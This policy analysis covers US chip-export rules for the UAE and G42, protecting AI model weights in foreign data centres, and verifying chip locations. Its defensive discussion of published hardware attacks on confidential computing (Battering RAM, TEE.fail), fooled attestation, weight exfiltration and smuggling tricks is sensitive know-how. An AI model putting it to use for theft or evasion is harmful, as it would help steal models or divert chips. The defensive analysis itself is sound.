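If the approval lapses, G42 can probably keep using the chips it already has, because continued use by the same company for the same purpose is not a new transfer, but it would need a licence to receive more. A customer that signs a five-year contract with G42 today may find that G42 cannot replace or add chips after four months, and should at least ask for the right to terminate if the approval ends.

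### How the November rule affects the list

BIS does not mention the UAE list in its summary of the November rule, so the July approvals presumably stand. It is unclear whether companies that are not on the list still need a licence for the most powerful chips. In July, BIS based its control on those chips for the UAE on the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, which it had stopped enforcing almost everywhere else and rescinded in November. The UAE is no longer in D:4 and is not one of the five countries that BIS added.

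It would be unwise for an unlisted Emirati company to rely on the argument that it no longer needs a destination licence. BIS said its new controls added to "the current license requirements", which included the one for the UAE. The July rule also expressly requires a licence to ship the weaker chips in 3A090.b to the UAE, and BIS can hardly have meant to control those while dropping the requirement for stronger ones. An exporter should confirm this in the amended section 742.6 before shipping.

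The November rule also left the UAE with lighter reporting requirements than Malaysia. The July approvals require nothing comparable to the monthly reports that exporters must file for US-owned sites in Malaysia, although US officials have worried for years that chips might reach China through the UAE.

### The case for the waiver

BIS justified the July rule mainly by the UAE's value as a military and commercial partner. It cited the country's help in the war with Iran, its status since 2024 as a Major Defense Partner, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. It also credited the UAE with an effective export-control system, which is the only one of these reasons that has much to do with whether chips there are safe.

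A better argument is that the waiver puts more of the world's computing power under American management. Eight of the ten companies on the list are American, and the 2025 deal reserved 80 per cent of the chips for US companies. As in Malaysia, US authorities have more power over an American operator than over a local one. But this justifies including only the American companies. BIS could have approved those eight and kept requiring licences for G42.

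Supporters of chip sales to the Gulf also fear that a refusal would send buyers to Chinese suppliers, above all Huawei. The strength of this argument depends on whether Huawei could deliver enough good chips, and the UAE's long wait for Nvidia chips suggests that it did not see Huawei's as a full substitute. Besides, the July rule doesn't require anyone to give up Chinese equipment, so a listed company can buy American chips for one data hall and Chinese chips for another unless an unpublished agreement prevents it. Just Security found no visible Emirati concessions on relations with China or Russia.

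The United States had the most leverage over investment before it granted the approval, and seems to have used it in 2025. Since July it has had little leverage over the UAE government or the US companies, whose approvals don't expire. It still has some over G42 because of the April deadline. Emirati money also continues to go elsewhere. MGX, for example, is backing a data centre near Paris with the French developer Mistral.

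### The objections

Just Security mainly objects that the rule lets G42 buy chips "without the security conditions" of the earlier licences. Under section 750.7 of the EAR, people who accepted licence conditions are no longer bound by them once the same items can be shipped without a licence, so the terms on G42's first batch of Blackwells probably ended in July too. G42 may voluntarily keep its compliance system running, because it wants a new approval in April and has American customers to reassure.

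Just Security also warns that the US government now has less visibility and less legal authority in the Gulf, which could make it harder to protect model weights from theft. BIS can answer that it keeps an export control officer in the UAE and works with the local authorities. It can also remove a company from the list, and General Prohibition 10 still applies to anyone who knowingly handles diverted chips. But BIS can use these powers only after it learns of a problem, and the reports required by the old licences were one way for it to do so.

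The list covers only deliveries in the UAE. Deliveries to G42's sites in other countries fall under the rules for those countries, and an Emirati-owned data centre in France, for example, needed no destination licence even before July. Some of the criticism therefore overstates what changed, such as Just Security's description of G42 as free to buy millions of chips for data centres "at home and abroad".

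The conflict-of-interest charge is harder to assess. Before the November 2025 approvals, the UAE's national security adviser bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. Just Security says this link to G42's royal owner "may also have helped" produce the July rule. The timing doesn't prove that, and the administration had strategic reasons to favour an ally in a war. But outsiders can't rule out that influence, because BIS issued the rule without notice and comment, published no assessment of G42, and gave the power to approve companies to one cabinet secretary who works with the White House.

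Such suspicion is a practical risk for investors even if it is unfounded. According to Just Security, the decision may be vulnerable if Washington's leadership changes, and Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of intense congressional oversight of chip exports. BIS granted the waiver by amending the regulations and can withdraw it the same way, even partway through a data centre's working life.

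Just Security expects Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to ask for the same terms as the UAE, and doubts that the United States can keep favouring the UAE over them. Morgan Lewis expects the July rule to serve as the template. Each new list would make it harder to insist on conditions for the next country, since its negotiators could point to what G42 got.

### Chinese customers in the UAE

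Just Security warned in July that the waiver had removed the limits on remote use by Chinese companies, because those limits were licence conditions. That objection is somewhat weaker now because, four months later, section 744.24 restricted such use everywhere. BIS had already stated in the Federal Register that being on the UAE list does not override the end-use and end-user controls in part 744, which includes the new section. G42 should therefore need a licence like anyone else if one of its data centres exceeds the section's limit on computing power for companies with Chinese parents.

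That limit is tight for a large site. If G42 put 35,000 GB300s in one data centre, it could rent only 200 of them, or 0.6 per cent, to such companies. A Chinese developer could not openly train a leading model there.

A licence could have gone further by banning these customers altogether, covering the recommender systems that section 744.24 exempts, and requiring G42 to report who its customers were. Under the new section the operator has to check its customers, but the companies approved in July don't regularly send BIS a list of them. If a Chinese developer rented 5,000 chips through a Dubai company with no recorded Chinese parent, BIS would have to learn of it from an informant, an intelligence agency or G42 itself.

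Enforcement against government agencies is even harder. The UAE's armed forces can import advanced chips without a licence, and section 744.24 also applies to them. But the United States is unlikely to demand usage records from a partner's military or prosecute it. The section restores much of the legal limit that the waiver removed, but violations are still hard to find.

### The draft that tied chips to investment

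The administration considered general terms before it wrote special ones for the UAE. A draft from early 2026, which never took effect, would have made large chip orders conditional on inspections and on investment in the United States.

Around the same time, on 26 February, BIS sent the White House a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation". On 13 March the reviewing office announced that BIS had withdrawn it, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The government's regulatory agenda had described it as a "more streamlined framework" to replace parts of the AI Diffusion Rule. That description does not mention investment, so it is unclear whether the rule was the same draft. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the administration no longer intended to replace the AI Diffusion Rule.

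The draft's inspection condition is easier to justify than its investment condition, because inspections help to show whether the chips are still there and who is using them. Investing in the United States does not help with either, and requiring it favours rich buyers over careful ones. A Norwegian operator with excellent security and no sovereign fund behind it could have lost out to a Gulf company with worse security and more money. Still, a general rule would have let every buyer know the terms in advance, whereas the UAE negotiated its terms, and no other country can be confident of getting the same ones.

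### What a defensible waiver would require

A waiver can save months and still keep a licence's conditions, but only if BIS writes them into the waiver itself. Otherwise they end when the licence requirement does. The 2024 VEU programme worked roughly this way, and BIS could use it as the starting point for the Gulf.

The approval should name the data centre and cap its total computing power. G42's 35,000 chips, if they were all GB300s, would total 2.1 billion TPP. An operator that wanted to double that capacity would have to apply again, and BIS could review its record before deciding. BIS should also publish the security standard, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. Competitors could then prepare to meet it, and Congress could see whether BIS had relaxed it for a favoured company.

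Every approved operator should report its chips and its large customers each month, including customers that buy through resellers. US companies in Malaysia already depend on monthly reports, so BIS would have a model for the UAE. Inspectors need access to the site at short notice, and the host government has to agree to this in writing, because a US agency has no right to enter a building in Abu Dhabi. If the government later refuses entry, deliveries should stop until it lets inspectors in.

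It is also reasonable to give the operator and its customers some protection. A fixed term of about four years would match the life of the chips better than G42's 270-day term. BIS could reserve immediate withdrawal for cases such as diversion and respond to minor breaches by withholding new deliveries, which would give customers time to move their work elsewhere.

The Departments of Defense and Energy should have a vote on each approval, as they do on VEU status. Officials with a financial interest in the applicant or its owners should take no part in the decision, and BIS should publish its reasons. These steps would make future decisions easier to defend, though they wouldn't prove that past ones were honest.

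In the 100-megawatt example, avoiding a six-month wait for a licence would save an operator enough to pay 100 security and compliance staff for six years, though operators might still complain about the cost.

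## Protecting model weights in a foreign data centre

When a developer runs its model abroad, people outside its control can physically reach the machines that hold the weights. Local technicians replace failed parts, and contractors service the cooling. The host government can enter with a court order, or its intelligence service can recruit one of the technicians. Sites in the United States also have technicians and contractors, but there the developer doesn't usually have to plan for the local government trying to steal the weights.

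Most advice on protecting weights assumes that state attackers are far away. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, assesses 38 ways of stealing a model, from guessing passwords to military takeover. It mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret, but warns that weights are significantly harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power against targets on their own soil.

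### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and defined five security levels according to which attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres |
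| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted software interfaces to the weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

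A developer that trusts the host government and worries mainly about criminals or a disgruntled technician would aim for SL3. If it thinks the host's intelligence service might want the model, it needs at least SL4.

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable and expected that reaching it would take help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

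### How far developers have got

SL5 still seems to be a goal. A task force that includes security engineers from leading AI companies published a first draft of a standard in March 2026. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. They are planning for attackers with up to $1 billion and the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years. Nevo, RAND's lead author, has also proposed a national programme to reach SL5, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

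It is harder to establish which of the lower levels developers have reached. The speaker in *Security*, a May 2025 talk published by FAR.AI, could give only a personal estimate because the companies' levels were not public. Outsiders can't infer the level from a list of safeguards either, since an attacker can bypass them by stealing one forgotten copy of the weights from a poorly protected server.

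General standards for data centres leave gaps. According to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* says that monitoring tools that work in an ordinary office network may not cope with the volume of data in an AI cluster, and that commercial standards rarely require enough protection against the radio signals that electronics give off.

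Standards bodies have begun to fill these gaps. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* reports that the European body ETSI has published security requirements for AI computing platforms, covering models, training and serving users. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted a threat analysis to inform its future guidelines. Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* summarises the draft.

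RAND lists compliance with FedRAMP High as one of many SL4 measures. BIS modelled its 2025 security terms, since abandoned, on this US cloud standard. Meeting FedRAMP High therefore does not show that an operator can keep out state attackers.

A foreign site that serves customers could not comply with the SL5 draft. Thiergart and colleagues allow no connection between the protected network and the outside world, because they designed the draft for developing models and using them internally. They assume a developer close to automating AI research, whose models are worth more for internal use than for serving customers. RAND also exempted models in public use from its strictest isolation rule and called for more research on how to serve them at SL5.

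The draft would also be hard to apply to an existing building. The protected rooms need continuous walls, floors and ceilings, plus shielding against radio signals, and they can't have windows unless safety codes require them. In the opening example, the developer wanted the foreign site because it was available a year early. Rebuilding it to this standard could use up much of that year.

### From encrypted file to running model

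With today's hardware, a developer can keep the weights encrypted except while the chips are using them. At each stage, the developer relies on different safeguards and has to trust different people and companies.

The developer first encrypts the weights at home with a random key and uploads the result, so someone who steals a disk abroad can't read them. The operator can still delete the file or refuse to return it, but keeping the contents secret depends only on the developer's own staff and the cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of this kind, but the attack works only on a weakened version and does not affect systems in use.

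The key stays in the United States, in hardware that resists extraction. Thiergart and colleagues require two authorised people to approve critical operations on the weights or their keys, and suggest splitting secrets so that neither person can act alone. The developer depends on those employees, the network link and the US government, which might forbid it to send the key. If the link failed after a power cut, the restarted servers would have no key. At the rate worked out earlier, a day's stoppage would cost the 50-megawatt site about $1.4 million.

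Before sending the key, the developer needs evidence of what the server abroad is running. Confidential computing can provide this and also keeps data encrypted in memory. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that it separates three roles: the cloud company runs the chip, the chip maker secures it, and the customer controls the data. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia introduced the technology for AI chips with its Hopper generation. The H200s in the example belong to that generation.

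In remote attestation, the server's hardware calculates a digital fingerprint of each piece of software loaded at startup and signs the list with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The developer's key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of approved software. It also sends the server a fresh random number to include in the signed record, so that nobody can pass off an old record as a new one.

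To rely on attestation, the developer has to trust the chip makers and everyone who handled the chip's secret key. That may mean trusting several companies. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips still rely on a protected area of the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, so the developer must trust Intel or AMD as well as Nvidia. Attestation also doesn't show who has physical access to the machine.

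The protected software on the server creates a temporary pair of keys and puts the public one in its signed record. If the record is in order, the key service encrypts the weight key with that public key and sends it to the protected software, which alone can decrypt it. The message crosses the operator's network, but the operator can't read it. The developer has to trust the signed record and the cryptography used in the exchange.

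In December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found none in NIST's post-quantum standards, and they plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027. The two companies see no immediate threat to the public, but a spy who records an exchange protected by older methods may be able to decrypt it later. A developer should therefore use the post-quantum standards when it sends keys for its weights abroad.

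The server then decrypts the weights inside protected memory. Software outside that area, including the operator's administration tools, should not be able to read them. But the chip's computing cores can't work on encrypted numbers, so the protected memory has to hold the weights in readable form. The developer therefore relies on the chip's design and on everyone who can open the server. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a review of Nvidia's system, found it a major step forward that protected most of the data but not always the information around it. The system is also hard for outsiders to check because parts of the design are proprietary.

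Once the model is running, the developer depends on its own serving software to protect the weights. Attestation shows that the server loaded the approved program, but not that the program is free of flaws. RAND recommends giving the software only simple forms of access to the weights and including as little outside code as possible. Thiergart and colleagues go further and require the chips to run only signed code. They warn that an attacker might still combine approved operations, each harmless on its own, into a sequence that leaks data, and that current systems have nothing to prevent this.

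At the end of the session, the software clears the memory and the key service refuses further requests. The operator can't decrypt the file on the disk without a key. The developer can also make each approval expire after, say, a day. But a server that has already loaded the weights keeps them until its software deletes them or someone cuts the power. Erasing this authorised copy doesn't prove that no other exists, so the developer has to trust that nobody made one in the meantime.

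### Attacks by people who can open the server

Confidential computing was one of the few subjects on which RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed. They considered it the strategic next step for protecting weights, but not yet ready for general use in mid-2024. But in 2025, academic researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could cheaply defeat leading versions of it.

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham extracted sensitive data from protected servers with Intel and AMD processors, using a device that cost less than €50. The attack, which they called Battering RAM, left no trace. They said Intel and AMD could not easily fix the weakness because it was in the hardware. They gave data-centre maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as examples of how an attacker might get access.

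In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that also worked on servers with newer memory. Their equipment cost less than $1,000. SecurityWeek reported that they also defeated the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips, because it relies on the protection of the main processor. A developer could therefore receive a convincing record from a machine that was not protecting the weights, and send that machine the key.

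The chip makers did not dispute the results. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that the company considers such physical attacks out of scope, meaning it does not design its products to withstand them. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and says the company does not plan to provide mitigations. Thiergart and colleagues note that the commercial threat models for Nvidia's Blackwell also exclude physical attacks.

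That limit is defensible for an ordinary cloud customer, who mostly worries about hackers and other tenants and can leave the building's security to the cloud company. It is a poor fit for a developer that distrusts the people in the building. The makers have in effect left physical security to guards and locks, which abroad are subject to the host government.

Some attacks don't require anyone to open the server. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan, a processor generation from 2021, that revealed the root secret behind its attestation. A developer can configure its key service to reject records from Milan servers, or from any other server model with a known flaw, but it then has to replace those machines or leave them idle.

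These experiments took place on researchers' own equipment. Stealing a leading model from a guarded site would be harder, because a thief would need time at the right server and a way to get a terabyte of data out of the building. Confidential computing still blocks an operator's employee who has administrator passwords but no access to the machine room. Even so, a developer should not rely on it as the only barrier against a host government.

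### Limits on outgoing data

A model's weights are much larger than its answers. IAPS calls them "uniquely defensible" for this reason, since nobody can memorise a terabyte, and sending it out unnoticed is difficult. The developer can exploit the difference in size by installing hardware that can't send data out of the site above a set rate. Even a thief whom nobody detects would then need a long time to copy the model:

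time = file size ÷ rate

At 1 megabyte per second: 10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁶ bytes per second = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days

At 10 kilobytes per second: 10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁴ bytes per second = 10⁸ seconds, or about 3 years

A twelve-day theft would give the security team some time to notice, and most models would lose much of their value over three years. Both times would halve if the model were stored at half a byte per weight, which is often possible with little loss of quality. The limit on outbound data doesn't slow the developer's own updates, because new versions are sent into the data centre.

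A tight limit on outgoing data is impractical for a site that serves the public. Suppose that each eight-chip server in the example produces a total of 5,000 tokens a second, and that each token takes up four bytes. Each server sends out 20 kilobytes of text a second, so the site's 3,750 servers produce 75 megabytes of legitimate traffic a second. At that rate, a terabyte could leave in 3.7 hours. A thief who hid the data in 1 per cent of the traffic would need about 15 days.

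The developer can get more protection by separately limiting how fast each small group of servers can send data out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes groups of 128 chips with fast links inside the group and a very slow link to the outside. The paper proposes this to stop countries from secretly training models, but it would also slow theft. In the example, such a group contains 16 servers and needs 320 kilobytes a second. At that limit, a thief who controlled one group would take 36 days to send out the weights. A thief who controlled every group could send a different part of the file from each and would again need only 3.7 hours. The separate limits therefore help only if someone who breaks into one group can't easily get into the others.

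Thiergart and colleagues also suggest reducing legitimate traffic, for instance by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the protected area. Their draft gives no specific rate. They acknowledge that the method assumes a model much larger than the output its users need, and that developers have to use other controls where this isn't true. One example would be a model that generates video for thousands of customers.

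RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to business. The arithmetic suggests that who is right depends on the site. A limit of 10 kilobytes a second might suit a small research team that asks for short summaries, but it would not support even one busy server in the example.

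A limiter also depends on the physical security of the room it is in. A technician who can connect a cable that bypasses it, or carry out a portable drive, can take the weights without being slowed by the limit.

### Copying a model through its answers

People can learn from a model's answers under any limit that leaves the service usable. RAND's list of ways to steal a model includes two that rely on this. In model extraction, an attacker infers the model's properties from its responses, and in distillation, the attacker trains another model to imitate it. The imitation won't have the same weights and may be worse, but it may be good enough for the attacker's purpose.

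Training on a model's answers also requires moving much less data than stealing its weights. If a rival wanted 10 billion tokens of answers, they would come to 40 gigabytes at four bytes each, or 4 per cent of the weight file. Sending them out of the site would take 11 hours at 1 megabyte a second, or 46 days at 10 kilobytes a second. The rival would be competing with other users for that capacity, but the traffic would not look like stolen weights because the site is supposed to send out answers.

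RAND's measures include limiting each account's queries and looking for suspicious query patterns. However, a rival can spread its queries over many accounts, and RAND's experts were very uncertain how well defences against AI-specific attacks would work. Moving the servers back to the United States would not help much, because the rival needs only an ordinary customer's access.

### Staff and contractors

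RAND's experts agreed that insiders were a major risk. An attacker can bribe or threaten an employee, or get its own candidate hired. Under the scheme Thiergart and colleagues describe, the company sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity and vets people more thoroughly as their access increases. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. For the top two levels, the company also interviews the employees and their referees. It repeats the screening every 13 to 18 months.

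Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting is "inherently limited", since a company can't search government intelligence files. They leave open how to screen non-US citizens and staff in international offices to an equivalent standard, which is the main question for a site abroad. The developer could ask the host government to help with background checks, but that government, which may be the one the developer is worried about, would then learn who has access to the weights.

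Under the draft, only people with the highest clearance may enter the protected rooms unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else needs a continuous escort, including engineers repairing servers. Keeping two people on duty around the clock takes 336 working hours a week. Allowing for holidays and training, each two-person post needs nearly ten employees, which costs about $1.4 million a year at the $150,000 per person assumed earlier. The 100 security and compliance staff in the earlier cost comparison could cover about ten such posts if they did nothing else.

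The two-person rule works best when no single person or agency can easily pressure both employees. Two local employees may have families in the same city and be subject to the same secret order. A developer could pair a local employee with one from its home country, although the host government can still refuse the foreign employee a visa.

Giving fewer people access also helps. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with authorised access fell to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggests that better interfaces can ease this conflict by letting engineers work with a model without being able to copy it. Access is easier to limit at a foreign site that only serves customers, because its technicians need to replace drives and power supplies but nobody there needs to see decrypted weights.

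The developer should also keep its research away from such a site, because limits on outgoing data do not prevent all the ways it can leak. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a valuable method for building models, unlike a set of weights, can leak in a short conversation or from a glance at a screen.

### Tampering and hardware supply

Because Battering RAM leaves no trace in the server, the developer needs other evidence that someone has opened it. It can seal the racks, put cameras and motion sensors in the room, and send the recordings to its own staff in its home country. If a seal breaks or a camera stops transmitting, the key service can stop releasing keys to that rack. The draft takes its alarm rules from US facilities for classified material, where guards must respond within 5 minutes if the material is out in the open and 15 if it is locked away. The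 developer has to choose who will respond to alarms at the foreign data centre, and judge whether those guards would stop an officer of their own government.

Electronics give off signals that can reveal what they are processing, and someone at a distance can pick up these signals without breaking a seal. Thiergart and colleagues therefore require shielded racks for systems that handle the most sensitive models. The shielding must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold reduction in power.

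They also want the AI chips themselves to resist tampering wherever data is unencrypted, including in the computing cores and memory. A chip might erase its contents in response to an intrusion. This would protect the weights better than guards can, because it would still work after someone had taken over the building.

An attacker can also alter the hardware before it arrives. A server for a foreign site may pass through a chip factory, an assembler, a freight company and the host country's customs. A back door installed in a chip during manufacture can bypass every later safeguard, including attestation.

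A draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires buyers to test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. The buyer checks that the server can't read the chip's protected memory, that attestation works, and that the chip rejects unsigned software. The buyer also checks critical parts for physical changes, for example with X-rays. Where two protected sites exchange data, the draft requires two encryption devices in series from different suppliers, so that a back door in one does not expose the traffic.

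These checks will catch counterfeits and crude changes more reliably than the most sophisticated tampering by a state. Checking a sample can also miss a few altered servers among 3,750, and one may be enough to steal the weights because each server holds a complete copy. The developer could reduce the risk by buying through its usual suppliers, having its own staff accompany shipments, and guarding spare parts as closely as the servers. Repairs would then take longer than if the local operator could order a replacement power supply itself, and a site with thousands of servers needs replacements constantly.

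### Which threats remain

Some threats depend little on the host country, while others become more serious when the host government wants to obtain the model. The table assumes that the developer uses all the safeguards available for current chips and serves the model to the public from the site.

| Threat | Effect of the safeguards | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals a disk or backup | Blocked | The key is in another country |
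| The operator's administrator tries to read the weights remotely | Mostly blocked | Protected memory keeps out other software, unless the chip or serving program has a flaw |
| A hacker sends the weights out over the network | Delayed | Limits on outgoing data, from hours to weeks at a busy site |
| A bribed or threatened technician opens a server | Delayed | Escorts, seals and the two-person rule |
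| The host government controls the building and opens a running server | Left open | Chip makers exclude physical attacks, and the guards may have to obey |
| A state alters chips or servers before delivery | Left open | Tests on a sample can miss a few altered machines |
| A rival imitates the model from its answers | Left open | The site has to send out answers |

If the host government arrives with a warrant after the developer has shut down the servers, it gets encrypted disks. It has a better chance of getting the weights if it acts while the model is running, or if it secretly compromises a server beforehand. The developer's protection then depends largely on noticing the intrusion in time.

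Chips that resist physical attack would close much of this gap, but manufacturers have to design that protection in from the start. Thiergart and colleagues say this takes years, and are unsure whether suitable chips will be available by 2028 or 2029. A foreign data centre that opens in 2027 and replaces its chips every four years may therefore have to wait until 2031 to get them.

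## Checking where the chips are and who uses them

A forbidden user can gain access to an advanced chip in a foreign data centre in two ways. Someone can smuggle the chip to China, or a Chinese company can rent it over a network while it stays in its rack. An inspector who counts chips may catch the smuggling but not the renting, because every serial number can be in order at a site full of forbidden customers. Customer checks won't reveal that servers are missing.

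### Counting the chips

An audit begins with a list of serial numbers for the chips that should be at the site, and BIS may not have that list. As Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, licence applications and export filings record what a buyer has received over time, not what is in a building today. BIS's general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs, although data centres with VEU status must keep them.

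An inspector who has a list doesn't need to check every chip. If a share m of the chips is missing, the chance that a random sample of n chips includes at least one missing chip is about:

chance = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of the chips are missing, an inspector who checks a sample of 59 has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1 per cent are missing, or 300 of the example's 30,000 H200s, the inspector needs a sample of about 300 for the same chance.

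The calculation assumes that the inspector can recognise a genuine chip. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to export $2.5 billion of its servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used non-working replicas, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to replace servers already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check people's credentials and test whether the servers work. For stronger proof, they suggest attestation by a powered-on chip.

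Inspecting by video costs less than a visit. An auditor can watch through fixed cameras or direct an employee carrying a portable one. Because an operator could substitute AI-generated video, the auditor should make unpredictable requests, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. Avellar and Grunewald still rate both kinds of video check as less effective than a visit.

They also propose that BIS ask owners to send randomly chosen chips to a US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. Data centres already replace failed chips, at a rate of about 0.45 per cent a year in a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips that the researchers cite. At the example's site, that would be 135 chips a year. A smuggler could meet the deadline by flying a chip from southern China to Malaysia in an afternoon, but repeating the trip for every request would be expensive, and each trip would give customs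 officers another chance to find the chip.

### Locating a chip by network delay

A location check uses a trusted server at a known address. The server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key and returns it, and the server measures how long this took. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

maximum distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

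A 10-millisecond round trip therefore puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign its answer.

Whether that is good enough depends on the map. The table uses approximate straight-line distances for two imaginary sites.

| Claimed site | Trusted server | Round trip | Maximum distance | Does it rule out China? |
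|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johor, Malaysia | Singapore | 10 ms | 1,000 km | Yes, Hainan is about 1,950 km away |
| Johor, Malaysia | Singapore | 25 ms | 2,500 km | No |
| Hanoi, Vietnam | Hanoi | 1 ms | 100 km | Yes, the border is about 130 km away |
| Hanoi, Vietnam | Hanoi | 5 ms | 500 km | No |

The 10-millisecond result rules out China but doesn't prove that the chip is in Malaysia, because Singapore and parts of Indonesia and Thailand are also close enough to produce it. To distinguish Johor from Singapore, BIS would need a server in Johor and a round trip of a fraction of a millisecond, but the chip may need longer than that just to sign its answer. Delay checks can therefore help to detect smuggling to China from most of Southeast Asia, but not a move to a neighbouring country, even though that move may also need a licence.

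A slow answer is weak evidence that a chip is far away, because indirect routes and congestion also lengthen the delay, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out. A fast answer is much better evidence that the chip is nearby, since an owner can add delay but can't make a signal travel faster than light. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) therefore uses delays only to reject false claims. For example, a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 3 milliseconds cannot be in Norway.

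Radio links and hollow-core fibre carry signals at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, faster than the 200-kilometre figure, so a cautious inspector would extend the 1,000-kilometre circle to 1,500. Hainan is still outside the larger circle. Systems that instead estimate distance from typical internet delays are easier to fool, because a smuggler with a fast private line can make a distant chip look close.

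The inspector must also confirm that the reply came from the right chip. A smuggler who extracted the chip's secret key could move the chip to China and leave another device at the old site to reply. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences rather than by a secret key. Their program makes parts of the chip race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed forms a fingerprint. In a trial on 24 rented H200s, the method matched 98.8 per cent of single runs to the right chip, and 100 per cent when it used the better of two runs.

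The method is far from ready for a site with 30,000 chips. At the same accuracy, single runs would misidentify about 360 of them, and telling 30,000 chips apart is harder than telling 24 apart. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so a smuggler who made the program 1 per cent faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 kilometres. Tee and Happel acknowledge this weakness and say the fingerprints also need testing at different temperatures and after transport.

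Chip makers have started to build location checks. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version has worked on Nvidia's H100, and that Nvidia is developing software that measures the signal delay between a chip and Nvidia's servers, reportedly starting with Blackwell chips. The software could help an honest operator show that its chips haven't moved, but it is opt-in, so a smuggler can decline to install it.

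### Objections to location checks

Cost is probably the weakest objection. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip's firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of trusted servers. Even the top of that range is less than the $15 million assumed earlier for security and compliance staff at a single site. A daily 2.9-second fingerprint test would use about 0.003 per cent of a chip's time.

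False alarms could cost more, because someone has to investigate them. If one check in a thousand failed for harmless reasons, daily checks of 30,000 chips would produce 30 false alarms a day. Requiring two independent failures before raising an alarm would reduce that to about one a month. Inspectors can also repeat a slow measurement and keep the fastest result, since congestion only adds delay. But either a broken cable or a theft can stop a whole site from responding. Chips that are in transit, in storage or switched off can't respond either.

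Operators may worry that regular checks would reveal when they expand or shut down part of a site. The exporter usually knows the address already, so the checks need only report whether each chip is inside its approved area, and they don't require access to anything the chip is computing.

The security objection is more serious. Every program that accepts messages from outside gives attackers another way in, and a foreign customer may fear that the US government would later use the same channel to disable its chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest an interface that only answers location requests. That would reduce the risk, but the customer would still have to trust whoever writes the firmware updates.

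Location checks also conflict with efforts to protect model weights. The developer wants a security gateway to inspect and limit all outgoing traffic, but each millisecond of delay it adds extends the radius within which the chips could be by 100 kilometres. Moving the trusted server inside the building would avoid the delay, but the host government could then tamper with it too.

### The Chip Security Act

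Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make some form of location check compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer abroad. The Act might not cover chips already abroad that stay where they are.

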